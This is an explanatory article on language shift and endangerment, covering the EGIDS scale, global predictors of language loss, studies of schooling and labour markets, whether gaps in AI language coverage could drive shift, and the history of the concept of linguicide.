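# AI language coverage and language loss: evidence from language shift and linguicide

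## What language shift is, and the claim about AI

Language shift is a community's move from its own language to a dominant one, which has more power and reach where the community lives. It usually takes generations. Adults seldom abandon a language they already speak, but they raise their children in another. So a language can disappear while its community flourishes. In Australia, the number of first-language speakers of Bardi fell for more than a century while the Bardi population grew.

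Imagine a Hakka family in Taiwan, where Hakka is a minority language and Mandarin is dominant. The grandmother grew up speaking Hakka at home, in the market and at the temple, and learned Mandarin later. Her son speaks Hakka with her and with old neighbours, but he went to school in Mandarin and works in it. He and his wife speak Mandarin to their daughter because they want her to do well. The girl understands when her grandmother calls her to dinner in Hakka, but she answers in Mandarin. She won't be able to pass Hakka on to her own children, although nobody in the family decided to give it up.

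Intergenerational transmission, the passing on of a first language from parents and elders to children, broke down in this family while the language still had a fluent speaker in his thirties. Language death, the point at which no native speakers remain, would come only when the last people of the son's generation died, perhaps fifty years later and long after the outcome was settled.

Sometimes a state forces language shift. *Language endangerment* (Bromham, 2023), a review by an evolutionary biologist, gives the examples of removing children from their families and punishing people for speaking an Indigenous language. Linguicide is the killing of a language by deliberate policy, though some authors also apply the word to knowing neglect, a use that others dispute. Shift also happens without force. Schools and employers may use only the dominant language, or a community may change its language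 as it migrates or takes up new work. If poor AI support matters at all, it most resembles schools and employers offering nothing in a community's language.

Sociolinguists describe everyday language shift in terms of domains, which are spheres of life such as home, school, work or worship that each have a usual language. Paul Lewis and Gary Simons of SIL International, which publishes the language catalogue Ethnologue, explain in *Assessing Endangerment* (2010) that a domain combines certain people, a place and a topic, and that the choice of language there becomes a norm over time. For example, a grandmother may expect Hakka at the temple and her son Mandarin at the office. A community can keep such a division indefinitely, for instance by talking in one language and writing in another, an arrangement called diglossia. But if the norms erode, the minority language loses domains in which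 people used to expect it. Parents may then conclude that it is worth less to their children than the other language, and it starts to lose speakers as well.

### Placing a language on the scale

The American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman based a scale on this reasoning in his book *Reversing Language Shift* (1991). His Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale has eight levels, and a higher number means more disruption. At level 1, people use the language in government, education, work and mass media across a whole country. At level 6, they use it only in speech, but all generations speak it and children learn it first. At level 7, parents know the language but do not pass it on, and at level 8, only grandparents still speak it.

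Lewis and Simons admired Fishman's scale but found it awkward to use. It had no level for international or extinct languages. Its level 6 combined communities where the language was stable with communities that had begun to lose it, though the two need different help. It also gave the least detail about endangered languages, where someone planning a revival needs it most. Their replacement, the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS), keeps Fishman's numbering but splits levels 6 and 8 in two and adds levels 0, 9 and 10, for a total of thirteen. Levels 0 to 5 differ mainly in how much governments, markets, media, schools and writing support the language. Levels 6a to 10 differ in who speaks and learns it.

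| Level | Label | Who speaks the language |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations; children learn it as their first language |
| 6b | Threatened | All generations, but only some parents pass it on |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents speak it among themselves; none pass it on |
| 8a | Moribund | Only grandparents still speak it actively |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | Only grandparents or older people, who rarely get the chance |
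| 9 | Dormant | Nobody, beyond symbolic use; an ethnic community still identifies with it |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody, and no community identifies with it |

The boundary between 6a and 6b is the most important to watch, and it is hard to notice from inside the community. At 6b many parents still pass the language on, and Lewis and Simons note that few people in the community may have any sense of danger. By level 7 not passing it on has become the norm, although recovery through the home is still possible because the language is most parents' own first language. Language death falls between 8b and 9. Many communities dislike the labels at the bottom of the table and prefer to call a language without fluent speakers "sleeping", partly because people do sometimes revive one. The Squamish nation in Canada has more than 4,000 members and very few first-language speakers, but a tenth of the community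 is learning the language in school and adult classes.

An analyst assigns a language to a level by following a decision tree, answering at most three questions. The first is what the language is used for. A language that no community identifies with is at level 10, and one that serves only as heritage is at level 9. If people with different first languages use it to talk to one another, its official status determines which of levels 0 to 3 it belongs to. If people use it at home, the analyst asks whether all parents are passing it on. If they are, the level depends on literacy. It is 4 if schools or other lasting institutions teach reading and writing in the language, 5 if literacy has only begun to spread, and 6a if there is little or no literacy. If some or all parents have stopped passing the language on, the level depends on the youngest generation of proficient speakers. It is 6b if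 they are children, 7 if they are parents, 8a if they are grandparents, and 8b if they are great-grandparents.

Proficient here means able to use the language for full social interaction in a variety of settings. The Hakka-speaking grandmother's granddaughter would not count, because she understands Hakka but does not speak it. If every family in her town had done what hers did, the town would be at level 7.

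The tree does not use the number of speakers, and Bromham gives two cases that show why. Neko has about 650 first-language speakers in a single village in Papua New Guinea, but it is not endangered because young people keep learning it. Domari has more than a quarter of a million speakers scattered across the Middle East and North Africa, but most of them are elderly, which puts it at about 8a.

### How many languages, and how many in danger

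Ethnologue lists 7,170 living languages in its 29th edition, published in February 2026. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) classifies the 7,159 languages in the previous edition as 3,193 endangered (nearly 45%), 3,479 stable and 487 institutional, meaning that governments, schools and the media use them. Some 88.1 million people, roughly 1% of the world's population, speak an endangered language as their mother tongue.

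Other catalogues give different figures. *GlottoScope*, a tally from the linguist-maintained catalogue Glottolog, lists 7,850 languages, 975 of them extinct. Of the remaining 6,875, 61% (4,169) range from threatened to nearly extinct. According to ICCROM's *UNESCO World Atlas of Languages*, UNESCO's atlas documents 8,324 languages, around 7,000 of them still in use. Bromham compared four databases and found that the share of endangered languages ranged from 43% to 63%.

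Part of the disagreement is over what to include. Ethnologue's "living" languages include some that nobody speaks as a first language, so long as a community still identifies with them, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026). Glottolog's compilers treat any language without first-language speakers as extinct, including Fanagalo, which people use every day in southern African mines. It can also be hard to tell a language from a dialect. The Endangered Languages Project, which hosts the Catalogue of Endangered Languages, gives doubtful cases their own entries, and its compilers warn that their total is therefore too high. They also found 133 entries for languages that might already be extinct.

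The scales also differ. The Catalogue scores a language on four factors: transmission (which counts double), number of speakers, trend in that number, and domains of use. A language as small as Neko gets 3 of 25 possible points for its size alone, and that 12% is enough to label it "vulnerable" even if every child in the village learns it. Glottolog uses the Catalogue's rating first wherever one exists, which may partly explain why its share of endangered languages is so high. The same language can get very different ratings. Bahing, in Nepal, has appeared as nearly extinct in Glottolog and as stable in Ethnologue.

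Year-to-year changes in these counts are therefore hard to interpret. Ethnologue listed 3,078 endangered languages in its 27th edition and 3,193 in its 28th, but its editors make thousands of corrections between editions, so the increase could as easily come from better information as from languages becoming more endangered. The catalogue listed 6,909 living languages in 2009, fewer than it does now, even though languages have continued to die since then. Working through the decision tree with people who know the community is a better way to assess a particular language than relying on a database.

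### The claim about AI

That AI endangers small languages is now a common warning. Massey University's *AI speaks English*, for example, presents research on AI for all languages as "helping prevent language loss through a widening digital divide". Between the digital divide and the lost language, though, lie several steps, and each could fail. Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. AI works worse in the minority language than in the dominant one.
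2. Bilingual speakers therefore use the dominant language when they use AI.
3. The habit spreads from AI to other domains, and eventually to the home.
4. Parents stop passing the minority language on.

The claim about AI starts with the coverage gap, the difference between what an AI system can do in one language and in another. The main cause is that developers train AI on text and recordings, and most languages have little of either in digital form. These are called low-resource languages. Manuel Mager Hois, an academic at Mexico's Universidad Iberoamericana, made this point about the Indigenous languages of the Americas in a lecture in September 2026, according to Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages in the age of AI* (2026). A gap can exist even when a company lists a language as supported. A chatbot may respond in Hakka but spell it inconsistently,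 mishear it, or switch to Mandarin halfway through. The proper test is functional parity, which means that a speaker can finish the same task equally well and with equal effort in either language.

The most careful account of how the gap in AI performance could change which language people use comes from work on Hakka. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, proposes that among people able and initially willing to use a minority language, poorer AI performance in it will lead more of them to use the dominant one. The proposition holds constant how well they speak each language, what the task demands and what they preferred beforehand. These conditions matter because bilinguals often change languages by choice, and it is no loss if a Hakka speaker likes to discuss spreadsheets in Mandarin. Switching here means using AI in the dominant language when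 one would have preferred the minority language. A log of which languages people typed cannot identify this, because a researcher also needs to know what they would have chosen had the AI worked equally well in both. Chang offers the proposition for testing and leaves the size and duration of the effect open.

If people do switch languages to use AI, whether the habit spreads depends on which domain AI enters. The son in the Hakka family already writes in Mandarin, so a chatbot that drafts his letters in Mandarin works in a domain that Hakka had already lost, and the two languages can keep their separate uses. But a voice assistant that the whole family talks to in the kitchen brings Mandarin into conversation at home, where Hakka was still in use. The same coverage gap could therefore be harmless in written work but serious in conversation, and evidence about office chatbots is a poor guide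 to the effects of voice assistants at home.

The last link rests on observations that predate AI and do not depend on it. Lewis and Simons, following Fishman, describe parents weighing what a language will be worth to their children, taking into account the domains where it is no longer used. Nobody can yet have observed how AI's influence on such decisions affects a generation of speakers. Chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, and the first children born since then are only now learning to read. For some years the best evidence of this effect will be what parents say and do with small children, along with analogies from earlier media and from schools.

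Language shift may in turn widen the coverage gap, because people who switch produce less writing and speech in the minority language, leaving developers with less new material to train on. Chang describes this feedback loop but considers it avoidable, since human correction, new data collection or a change in institutional support could interrupt it.

This chain does not apply to everyone whom AI serves badly. People who speak only the minority language, or too little of the dominant one to get by, cannot switch. They are excluded, meaning that they do not use AI at all because it does not work in a language they know. The harm may be large, for instance to a farmer who cannot ask about a crop disease or a patient who cannot make sense of a prescription, and it is a reason to build support whatever happens to the language. But parents who speak only one language will raise their children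 in it, so exclusion does not affect transmission in the short run. It could still contribute to shift if parents who are shut out decide that their children will not be, and push the dominant language at home, even if the parents never switched themselves.

The two harms therefore have to be studied differently. Researchers can measure exclusion by counting the people who cannot use AI at all, who will mostly be old, rural or with little schooling. To detect switching, they need to study bilinguals, who may use AI every day and so would not appear in a survey of people without access.

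EGIDS helps to show where the claim could apply. At level 8a, parents stopped passing the language on a generation ago, so AI cannot be the cause, though it might help or hinder a revival. At level 7, most parents have already stopped too, but AI can still affect how much they use the language among themselves and whether any of them change their minds. The claim could apply most at level 6b, where only some parents pass the language on, and at 6a if AI starts to disrupt a situation that has so far been stable. Glottolog classes 1,622 languages as threatened, which corresponds roughly to 6b.

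## What makes communities stop passing on a language

Parents in thousands of communities stopped passing on their language before chatbots existed. Families already weigh schools, jobs and the language of their neighbours and in-laws, so nobody can judge any effect of AI without some idea of how strong those pressures are. Researchers have measured these pressures by studying schools, roads and labour markets, not AI. Some compared nearly all the world's languages, which gives wide coverage but weak evidence of cause. Others followed one reform or one country, where cause is easier to establish but the result may not hold elsewhere.

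### The global pattern

Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, compared 6,511 spoken languages, over 90% of the world's total, to find out what endangered languages have in common. They placed each language on EGIDS, grouping levels 1 to 6a as "stable", and 37% were at 6b or worse. They collected 51 possible predictors of endangerment. Some describe the language, such as how many people speak it as a first language or whether it has a grammar and dictionary. Others describe the surrounding land, such as its roads, crops and climate. The rest are measured only for the country as a whole, such as its income, its average years of schooling and whether its laws provide for teaching in minority languages.

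Languages are hard to compare statistically because neighbouring and related languages tend to resemble one another. Two related languages in the same valley share a government, a climate and probably a road, so if both are endangered, they should not count as two independent pieces of evidence that roads endanger languages. The researchers therefore let each language's predicted level of endangerment depend partly on the levels of related languages, of nearby ones, and of those whose territory overlapped or almost touched its own. They also let each predictor's effect vary across twelve regions.

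To choose among the predictors, the researchers set aside a third of the languages. A program built candidate models on the rest, adding predictors one at a time if they improved the fit and dropping those that no longer contributed. The researchers then tested these models on the set-aside languages. They kept the predictors that appeared in more than a third of the models that did about as well as the best one, and re-estimated the result on all 6,511 languages. This procedure removes predictors that fit by chance, but not those that are merely correlated with the real cause.

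The final model explains 34% of the variation in endangerment, about as much as similar models of endangered species explain. Part of the remaining variation comes from history that no worldwide dataset records, such as massacres or the removal of children from their families.

Five factors predicted language endangerment across the world. The strongest was the number of first-language speakers, but this helps little in finding causes because endangerment largely means losing speakers. Languages were also more endangered where more of their neighbours were, which suggests that some pressures affect whole regions. The other three factors were roads, schooling and contact with other languages.

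Languages that border or overlap many others are less endangered on average, so contact with other languages does not by itself seem to put a language at risk. People who live among several small languages often learn their neighbours' languages and keep their own. Languages on islands or in rough terrain are no safer than others, despite their isolation.

Roads had the opposite association. Languages tend to be more endangered where the surrounding 10,000 square kilometres have denser roads. Bromham and colleagues checked whether road density simply reflected wealth or the growth of cities, but income, life expectancy and urbanisation did not predict endangerment in the same way. They suggest that roads bring outsiders in and take people from remote places to towns, where they need the language of commerce and government. This is an interpretation, but it fits the finding on contact. Connection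 to somewhere more powerful seems to endanger a language, and in that respect a Mandarin-speaking chatbot in a Hakka-speaking home is more like a road than like contact with a neighbouring language.

Languages were also more endangered in countries where people spend more years at school, and schooling was a much stronger predictor than income or the other economic measures. Policies of minority-language education made no detectable difference. The researchers think this may be because such policies vary so much in practice. The US Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for instance, mainly used children's home languages as a bridge to English. A Chinese law of 1984 promotes both regional languages and Mandarin, but some schools lack materials in the regional language, and some places give priority to Mandarin.

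### The forecast

Bromham and colleagues also estimated how many first-language speakers would still be alive in 40 and 80 years for each language that some or all parents had stopped passing on. They based these estimates on the number of speakers, the EGIDS level and the age structure of the population. They concluded that the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month, and that at least 1,500 languages could stop being spoken by the end of the century.

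The forecast assumes that no attempt at revival succeeds, which may make it too pessimistic. The model predicts that Alutiiq, in Alaska, will become more endangered, but the community has started a revitalisation programme that could prevent this. The forecast also assumes that languages now stable will stay stable, which may make it too optimistic. Yindjibarndi, in Western Australia, is at level 6a, but it has only 310 first-language speakers in an area where many languages are endangered or no longer spoken, and the model puts its expected level at 8. The forecast leaves out any further rise in schooling, for lack of an adequate way to project it. Adding projected changes in climate and land use made little difference to the results.

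A language dies decades after parents stop passing it on, so most of the losses forecast for the next few decades were determined before chatbots existed. A tripling of losses by 2060 should therefore be expected even without AI, and would not by itself be evidence that AI had sped up language loss.

### Does schooling cause language shift?

A comparison across countries cannot show that the link between schooling and language endangerment is causal. Australians spend far longer at school than Papua New Guineans, and Australia has lost far more of its Indigenous languages. But settlers in Australia also took Indigenous people's land, outnumbered them and removed children from their families. This history could have both destroyed languages and produced a rich state with long schooling, so the two could be correlated even if schooling caused no language loss. The schooling figures are also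 recent, while many communities shifted to other languages generations ago, so the schooling measured may have come after the loss.

The figures are also national averages, so every language spoken only in Australia gets the same number, although a child in a remote community may attend school much less than a child in Sydney. The data therefore cannot show that the people who went to school longer were the ones who gave up their language. The figures also count years of schooling regardless of which language teachers used.

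Some of the same researchers studied one remote community in northern Australia and found that, in every generation, people with more schooling used fewer elements of the Indigenous language. Comparing people within one community avoids the problem of averages, but families who keep their children in school may differ in other ways. The researchers' summary for general readers, *What is the future of the world's linguistic diversity?*, warns against concluding that education is bad for speakers of minority languages. Showing that schooling causes the difference would require comparing people who got more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their own wishes.

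A French law of 1833 required every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants to open a primary school for boys that taught French from approved textbooks. Most people in the countryside then spoke another language, such as Occitan or Breton. Municipalities just above and just below the threshold were probably much alike except that the law applied only to the larger ones, so Blanc and Kubo (2023), in *French*, compared the two groups.

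Blanc and Kubo used a survey from around 1900 to measure how far local speech was from French. One fieldworker had spent four years travelling the country and writing down how people pronounced 1,920 words and expressions. They took fifty everyday words and counted the changes needed to turn the local form into the one used near Paris, as a share of the word's length. In parts of the southwest, for example, the word for sky was *ceu*. In ordinary spelling, it takes two changes to turn that into the four-letter *ciel*, a distance of 0.5. Blanc and Kubo found that state schooling reduced the distance from French by at least 20%. *The Making of France* (Blanc 2026), a later version, reaches the same conclusion.

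This is the closest evidence that schooling in a dominant language changes what people speak, but it does not show that parents stopped passing a language on, because an Occitan village that had borrowed some French words would also count as closer to French. The law combined new schools, trained teachers, textbooks and inspectors, and many teachers punished children for speaking anything but French. The law seems to have worked largely because many people wanted education.

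Such policies can fail where people resist them. After the United States entered the First World War, some states banned teaching in German. Fouka (2023) found that German-American parents who objected to the bans put more effort into passing on their culture at home. She counts nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia among the cases where language policy in schools made people more alike, and the early twentieth-century United States among those where it sometimes had no effect.

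### The Catalan school reform

Under the Franco dictatorship, schools in Catalonia taught only in Spanish. A 1983 law introduced teaching in both Catalan and Spanish to all grades of compulsory school at once, so how many years of bilingual teaching people received depended on when they were born. People born in 1969 had just finished compulsory school and received none, those born in 1970 received one year, those born in 1976 received seven, and those born from 1983 on received ten.

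Caminal, Cappellari and Di Paolo (2018), in *Linguistic Skills and the Intergenerational Transmission of Language*, asked whether this changed the language people later spoke to their own children. They used surveys from 2008 and 2013 in which 3,667 parents rated their spoken Catalan from 0 to 10 and reported what they spoke with their first child on a scale from 1 (only Spanish) to 5 (only Catalan). Native Catalan speakers averaged 4.8 on this second scale and native Spanish speakers 2.6.

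The economists used only the differences in parents' Catalan skill that came from their year of birth. A simple comparison of parents with good and poor Catalan would mislead, because someone who loves Catalan culture will probably both learn the language well and speak it to their children. To account for general changes over time, the economists compared native Spanish speakers with native Catalan speakers of the same age, who already spoke Catalan fluently and whose speech the reform hardly affected.

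Each year of bilingual schooling raised native Spanish speakers' Catalan by 0.114 points, so ten years raised it by just over one point, or about 15%. Each extra point of skill moved the language they spoke with their first child 0.40 points towards Catalan (margin of error roughly 0.17 to 0.64). Ten years of bilingual schooling therefore moved parents nearly half a point, about a fifth of the gap between them and native Catalan speakers. The result held when the economists left out couples with different native languages, and when they left out people who identified with a language other than their mother tongue. As a check, they also tested false reform dates between 1963 and 1970 and, as expected, found no effect. The version published in a journal, Caminal, Cappellari and Di Paolo (2021), reaches the same conclusion.

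One weakness is that native Catalan speakers already scored near the top of the scale. If Catalan gained prestige after the dictatorship, their scores had almost no room to rise, while those of native Spanish speakers had plenty. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from that prestige rather than from schooling. The pretend reforms do not rule this out, since they involve only people who had left compulsory school by 1983.

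The reform does not seem to have made native Spanish speakers feel more Catalan. Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025), in *Bilingual Education and Identity*, found that each year of exposure made them about 0.9 percentage points less likely to call themselves "only Catalan", compared with a baseline of 15%. An earlier study found that the same reform strengthened Catalan identity, but it relied on a single survey from 2001, in which everyone born in the same year was also the same age. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the reform from the effect of being young. A single-year survey of teenagers and grandparents about AI and language will have the same problem.

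The main limit of the Catalan study as evidence on language shift is that it shows people taking up the weaker language, not giving it up. Nearly all native Catalan speakers in the survey also spoke excellent Spanish, yet 91% spoke only Catalan to their first child, so learning the dominant language need not lead parents to abandon their own. But Catalan has about six million daily speakers, support from a regional government and value in the job market, and the economists warn that their model does not fit societies where one language is undisputedly dominant.

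### Jobs and Indigenous languages in Mexico

In 2015, more than one in five Mexicans identified as Indigenous, but only a little over one in twenty spoke an Indigenous language. De la Fuente Stevens and Pelkonen (2021) studied in *Economics of Minority Groups* whether speaking an Indigenous language helps a man find work, and whether parents are more likely to pass on the languages that help.

Bilingual men earn about 9% less than men who speak only Spanish, but many of the Spanish-only speakers come from better-off families with no Indigenous background. To make a fairer comparison, the economists looked only at men aged 25 to 64 who identified as Indigenous, had lived in the area for years and had someone at home who spoke the main Indigenous language of the municipality. Among men of similar age and schooling in the same municipality, those who spoke the language themselves were 2.2 percentage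 points more likely to have a job than those who did not. They also earned about 5% more, although this estimate is less certain.

Spanish paid far better, with men who spoke both Spanish and an Indigenous language earning over a quarter more than those who spoke only the Indigenous language. But children learn Spanish at school anyway, so parents have to decide whether to add the Indigenous language. Its value seems to lie mainly in farming, where 43% of the bilingual men worked, compared with 16% of those who spoke only Spanish. It was most valuable for men with the least schooling. The economists compare it to insurance for people who may not find a place in the Spanish-speaking job market. The return was 2.0 points for Nahuatl, 3.3 for Maya and 7.8 for Chol, but for 22 of the 34 languages they could not reliably tell it from zero.

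They then analyzed 227,076 two-parent families in the 2015 census in which at least one parent spoke an Indigenous language. In 64.5% of these families, the children spoke it too. The table shows the difference associated with each factor, with the others held constant.

| Factor | Difference in the chance that children speak the language (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only one parent speaks it, rather than both | −44 to −47 |
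| Share of local people who speak it is 10 points higher | +4.4 |
| One more adult in the household speaks it | +4.5 |
| Mother has one more year of schooling | −0.7 |
| Father has one more year of schooling | −0.4 |
| Household is richer by one standard deviation | about −5 |
| Job return is 6.6 points higher, in the countryside | about +3 |
| Job return is 6.6 points higher, in towns | about 0 |

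The 6.6 points in the table correspond to two standard deviations, the difference between a language of little use in finding work and one of considerable use. The gain is small compared with that from having two parents who speak the language. It remained after the economists controlled for each group's size, wealth and education, so it does not simply reflect the language's prestige. The published version, De la Fuente and Pelkonen (2023), reports the same link.

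These findings are correlations based on differences among only 34 languages. The cause could also run the other way, since a language that most families pass on will keep its networks of farmers and traders and so stay useful for finding work. The estimates of the job return cover only men. Still, rural parents do seem to pass on a language more often when it helps people earn a living, so technology that changed which languages are useful at work could plausibly affect transmission. If its effect were no larger than this one, it would be easy to miss among other influences on transmission.

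### What to rule out before blaming technology

When a language declines in a particular community, someone who suspects AI should first ask these questions:

1. When did the decline begin? If the youngest fluent speakers are thirty, it began long before chatbots.
2. Did the language change, or only the count? A new edition of a catalogue or a different survey question can produce a decline on paper.
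3. Whom are people marrying? In Mexico, 73% of children spoke the Indigenous language when both parents did, but only 8% when just the mother did and 5% when just the father did.
4. Who lives there now? A new road, a factory or a lack of work can bring in speakers of the dominant language and take away speakers of the minority one.
5. Do grandparents still live with the children? A move to smaller households can remove the most fluent speakers from the home.
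6. What changed at school? Children may be staying in school longer, or teachers may have switched languages or started preparing pupils for high-stakes tests in the national language.
7. What happened to the work that people did in the language? In rural Mexico, a decline in farming could remove much of its economic value.
8. How well do the parents speak it? Parents who learned it poorly may find it tiring to use with a child, and the cause of that lies in their own childhood.
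9. Did television, smartphones or online video arrive at about the same time? They are technology too, but blaming them would call for a different remedy from blaming a chatbot.

The Mexican figures can be used to estimate how much of a decline ordinary causes could explain. In a hypothetical Nahuatl-speaking town, the share of families passing on the language falls from 70% to 60% over ten years, just as AI assistants become common. Over the same period, the share of Nahuatl speakers falls by 15 points, and the average schooling of mothers of young children rises by three years. Based on the table, the drop in speakers would be associated with a fall of about 6.6 points in the share of families passing on the language, and the extra schooling with a fall of about 2.2. Together they would account for nearly 9 of the 10 points.

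The sum is rough because the table compares families at one moment and doesn't show what happens when a town changes. It could also hide an effect of AI, if AI was one reason fewer people in the town spoke Nahuatl. A better test would compare the town with a similar one where assistants arrived later or already worked well in Nahuatl.

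## When language loss counts as linguicide

Some governments have set out to harm a language, which is usually called linguicide. Nobody in the hypothetical Nahuatl town did this. Whether anyone could fairly accuse a company of linguicide because its AI does not work in Hakka depends on what scholars and lawyers have meant by the word.

The Ukrainian linguist Jaroslav Rudnyckyj was an early user of the term "linguicide" and published an essay called *Language Rights and Linguicide* in Munich in 1967. He had been a student in Poland while its government was repressing Ukrainian schools, and he later sat on Canada's royal commission on bilingualism. Perin (2018), in *Un adversaire du bilinguisme officiel à la commission Laurendeau-Dunton*, argues that Rudnyckyj's ideas about language in Canada came largely from eastern Europe.

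The essay remained obscure. Amir Hassanpour, a Kurdish linguist from Iran, came across it while writing his dissertation in Illinois in the 1980s. As a child he could not legally speak Kurdish at school, and four times his mother burned the family's few Kurdish books and records because she feared the state would jail and torture her children. In *The Politics of A-political Linguistics*, Hassanpour recalls that no introductory linguistics textbook dealt with what he had lived through, and that linguicide was the right concept for it.

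He also credits Juan Cobarrubias, who in 1983 classified official attitudes towards minority languages and separated "attempting to kill a language" from "letting a language die". A government that jails people for publishing in Kurdish is attempting to kill the language. A government that allows publishing in Kurdish but pays for no Kurdish schools, broadcasts or signs may be letting it die. Only the second description could conceivably fit a technology company.

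The Finnish linguist Tove Skutnabb-Kangas did much to spread the term. She and Teresa McCarty defined linguicide as "the deliberate elimination of a language, without killing its speakers" (quoted in Language Education Policy Studies' *Language Marginalization and Linguicide*). She also called it linguistic genocide, and she mainly criticized schools. *Indigenous Children's Education as Linguistic Genocide and a Crime Against Humanity* (Skutnabb-Kangas and Dunbar, 2010) describes how a school can eliminate a language. A child starts lessons in a language she does not speak, under teachers who do not speak hers. Her own language never develops vocabulary for school subjects, and she and her parents come to think it is worth less. For a while she speaks it at home and uses the dominant language everywhere else. Later she uses the dominant language at home too, or raises her own children in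 it. Skutnabb-Kangas and Dunbar call such teaching subtractive because the child gains one language and loses the other, whereas additive teaching would leave her with both.

Skutnabb-Kangas and Dunbar's argument makes the distinction between killing a language and letting it die less sharp. They think a state that still teaches minority children only in the dominant language can no longer plead ignorance. Governments may once have believed that this helped the children, but researchers and UNESCO have documented the damage for decades. Such a state is also acting, because it runs the schools, chooses the teaching language and usually makes the children attend.

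### Language in the Genocide Convention

Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word genocide in 1944, meant it to cover the destruction of a group's culture and language as well as of its members. The UN Secretariat's first draft of the Genocide Convention followed him, dividing genocide into physical, biological and cultural kinds. The cultural kind included destroying a group's books, moving its children to another group, and prohibiting its language "even in private intercourse".

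A small committee of states rewrote the draft Genocide Convention in the spring of 1948. It voted three to two, with one abstention, to put cultural genocide in a separate article, partly so that governments could more easily state their views on it. The article covered deliberate acts "committed with the intent to destroy the language, religion, or culture" of a group. Its first example was banning the group's language in daily life or in schools, or banning publications in it.

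According to the committee's commentary, held in the United Nations archive, supporters of including cultural genocide said that there are two ways to suppress a human group: making its members disappear, or abolishing what makes them distinct without killing them. They argued that a convention against only the first would not fully achieve its purpose. Opponents replied that only physical genocide had the horror that had revolted the conscience of humanity, that nobody could say where cultural genocide began, and that human rights law was a better way to protect minorities. Lebanon's delegate wanted to go further by adding the placing of people in conditions calculated to make them renounce their language, religion or culture. Of everything proposed in 1948, this comes closest to describing a state that withholds support from a language without banning it, but the committee did not include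 it in its draft.

That autumn the General Assembly's legal committee voted to leave cultural genocide out of the Convention, except for the forcible transfer of a group's children to another group. Skutnabb-Kangas and Dunbar report that most of the opposition to including cultural genocide came from western states. Some feared spurious claims, and some did not want the Convention to interfere with assimilating minorities. The United States and Canada were apparently worried that Indigenous peoples would bring claims. The Assembly adopted the Convention on 9 December 1948, after a last Soviet attempt to amend it (United Nations, 1948).

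Linguicide is therefore not a crime in itself under the Convention. Skutnabb-Kangas and Dunbar consider whether it could fall under two acts that the final text does list, causing "serious bodily or mental harm" and forcibly transferring children. They think residential schooling might sometimes qualify as either. But a court would also need proof of intent to destroy the group, which tribunals and most scholars take to mean physical or biological destruction. Skutnabb-Kangas and Dunbar therefore consider a conviction unlikely. They think a case for crimes against humanity, which include persecution, would have somewhat better prospects, though perhaps only the most brutal schools would meet that standard.

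Some people who accept that states kill languages still object to calling it genocide. Zwisler (2021), in *Linguistic genocide or linguicide*, points out that the Miwok in the United States and the Pijao in Colombia lost their languages but remain distinct peoples. Calling their loss genocide implies that they no longer exist, an idea others have used to deny such groups their identity. Zwisler prefers the term linguicide, which covers bans and violence as well as schooling, media or economic policies that push out a threatened language. It does not cover every policy with this effect. In education, for instance, Zwisler counts only policies aimed at reducing or eliminating the use of the minority language.

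### Boarding schools and the ban on Kurdish

The clearest cases meet even the narrowest definition. In the late nineteenth century the United States and Canada took Indigenous children from their families and put them in boarding schools that forbade their languages. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the best-known American school, in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, said the aim was to "Kill the Indian in him and save the man." By 1894 the Canadian government could arrest children whose parents kept them at home, hold them at school, and imprison the parents. Some children stayed until they were eighteen.

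These schools attacked transmission directly. A child who spent ten years away from fluent adults and was punished for speaking the language came home less able to speak it and with good reason not to teach it. The results are visible in British Columbia, which has about half of Canada's Indigenous languages. According to UBC's *The Silent Genocide*, only about 5% of the Indigenous population there spoke one fluently around 2010, and 91.4% of those speakers were over 45, so very few people born after the mid-1960s had grown up fluent.

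We cannot tell from those figures how much of the loss the schools caused. The Endangered Language Alliance's *Human Rights* page attributes it mainly to the schools, but the same communities also lost their land and livelihoods, and many of their people died of disease. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to compare families whose children were sent to the schools with similar families whose children were not. The pressure also continued after the punishments ended. A. B. Nicholas, in Briarpatch's *lin•gui•cide*, argues that Canadian schools still commit linguicide when they teach in English or French and displace Indigenous languages.

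Turkey began suppressing Kurdish in 1925. Until 1991 it was illegal to speak the language even in private, and when Hassanpour was writing in 1999 it was still a crime to use it in political campaigns, schools or broadcasting. The state also stopped people from studying the language. In 1959 the army began a literacy programme with American help, and recruits whose first language was not Turkish often failed. The American team tried to map Kurdish dialects, partly by sending about 5,000 forms to army teachers. The army confiscated almost all the material before the team could process the results.

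Yet Kurdish survived, with 25 to 30 million speakers across several countries by the end of the century. Progressive International, an activist network, reports that 90% of Kurds still speak mostly Kurdish with their mothers, although the number who rely on Kurdish alone is falling rapidly. It adds that Kurdish became a language of resistance, much as some German-American parents put more effort into maintaining their culture when states banned German from schools. Most Kurdish children still lived with people who spoke Kurdish. The comparison with Canada suggests that taking children out of the home does more damage to a language than banning it outside the home, although Kurdish also had the advantage of many more speakers.

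Scholars disagree about cases with fewer outright bans. Iraq tolerated Kurdish as an official local language while pursuing Arabization, and writers have often called this "linguistic suppression". Salih (2021), in *kurdish linguicide in saddamist state*, argues that it was linguicide. Iran has often relied on promoting Persian and keeping Kurdish out of schools and most media. Hassanpour calls that linguicide as well, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *A stateless language*.

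### Did the parents choose?

Most language shift today happens without a ban on the language being lost. Nobody threatened the Hakka couple who speak Mandarin to their daughter. If they chose freely, it is hard to say who committed linguicide.

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged defended such parents in 1992. He described a speaker of Dahalo, a small language in Kenya, whose teenage sons spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he said this and was proud that they had been to school. Ladefoged asked who he was to say that the man was wrong. Nancy Dorian, a linguist who studied dying languages, replied the next year. As Zwisler summarises her, people who give up a language are usually at a social disadvantage and so are unlikely to be the real agents of its loss. The father may also be content while his grandchildren later resent losing a language they had no say in giving up.

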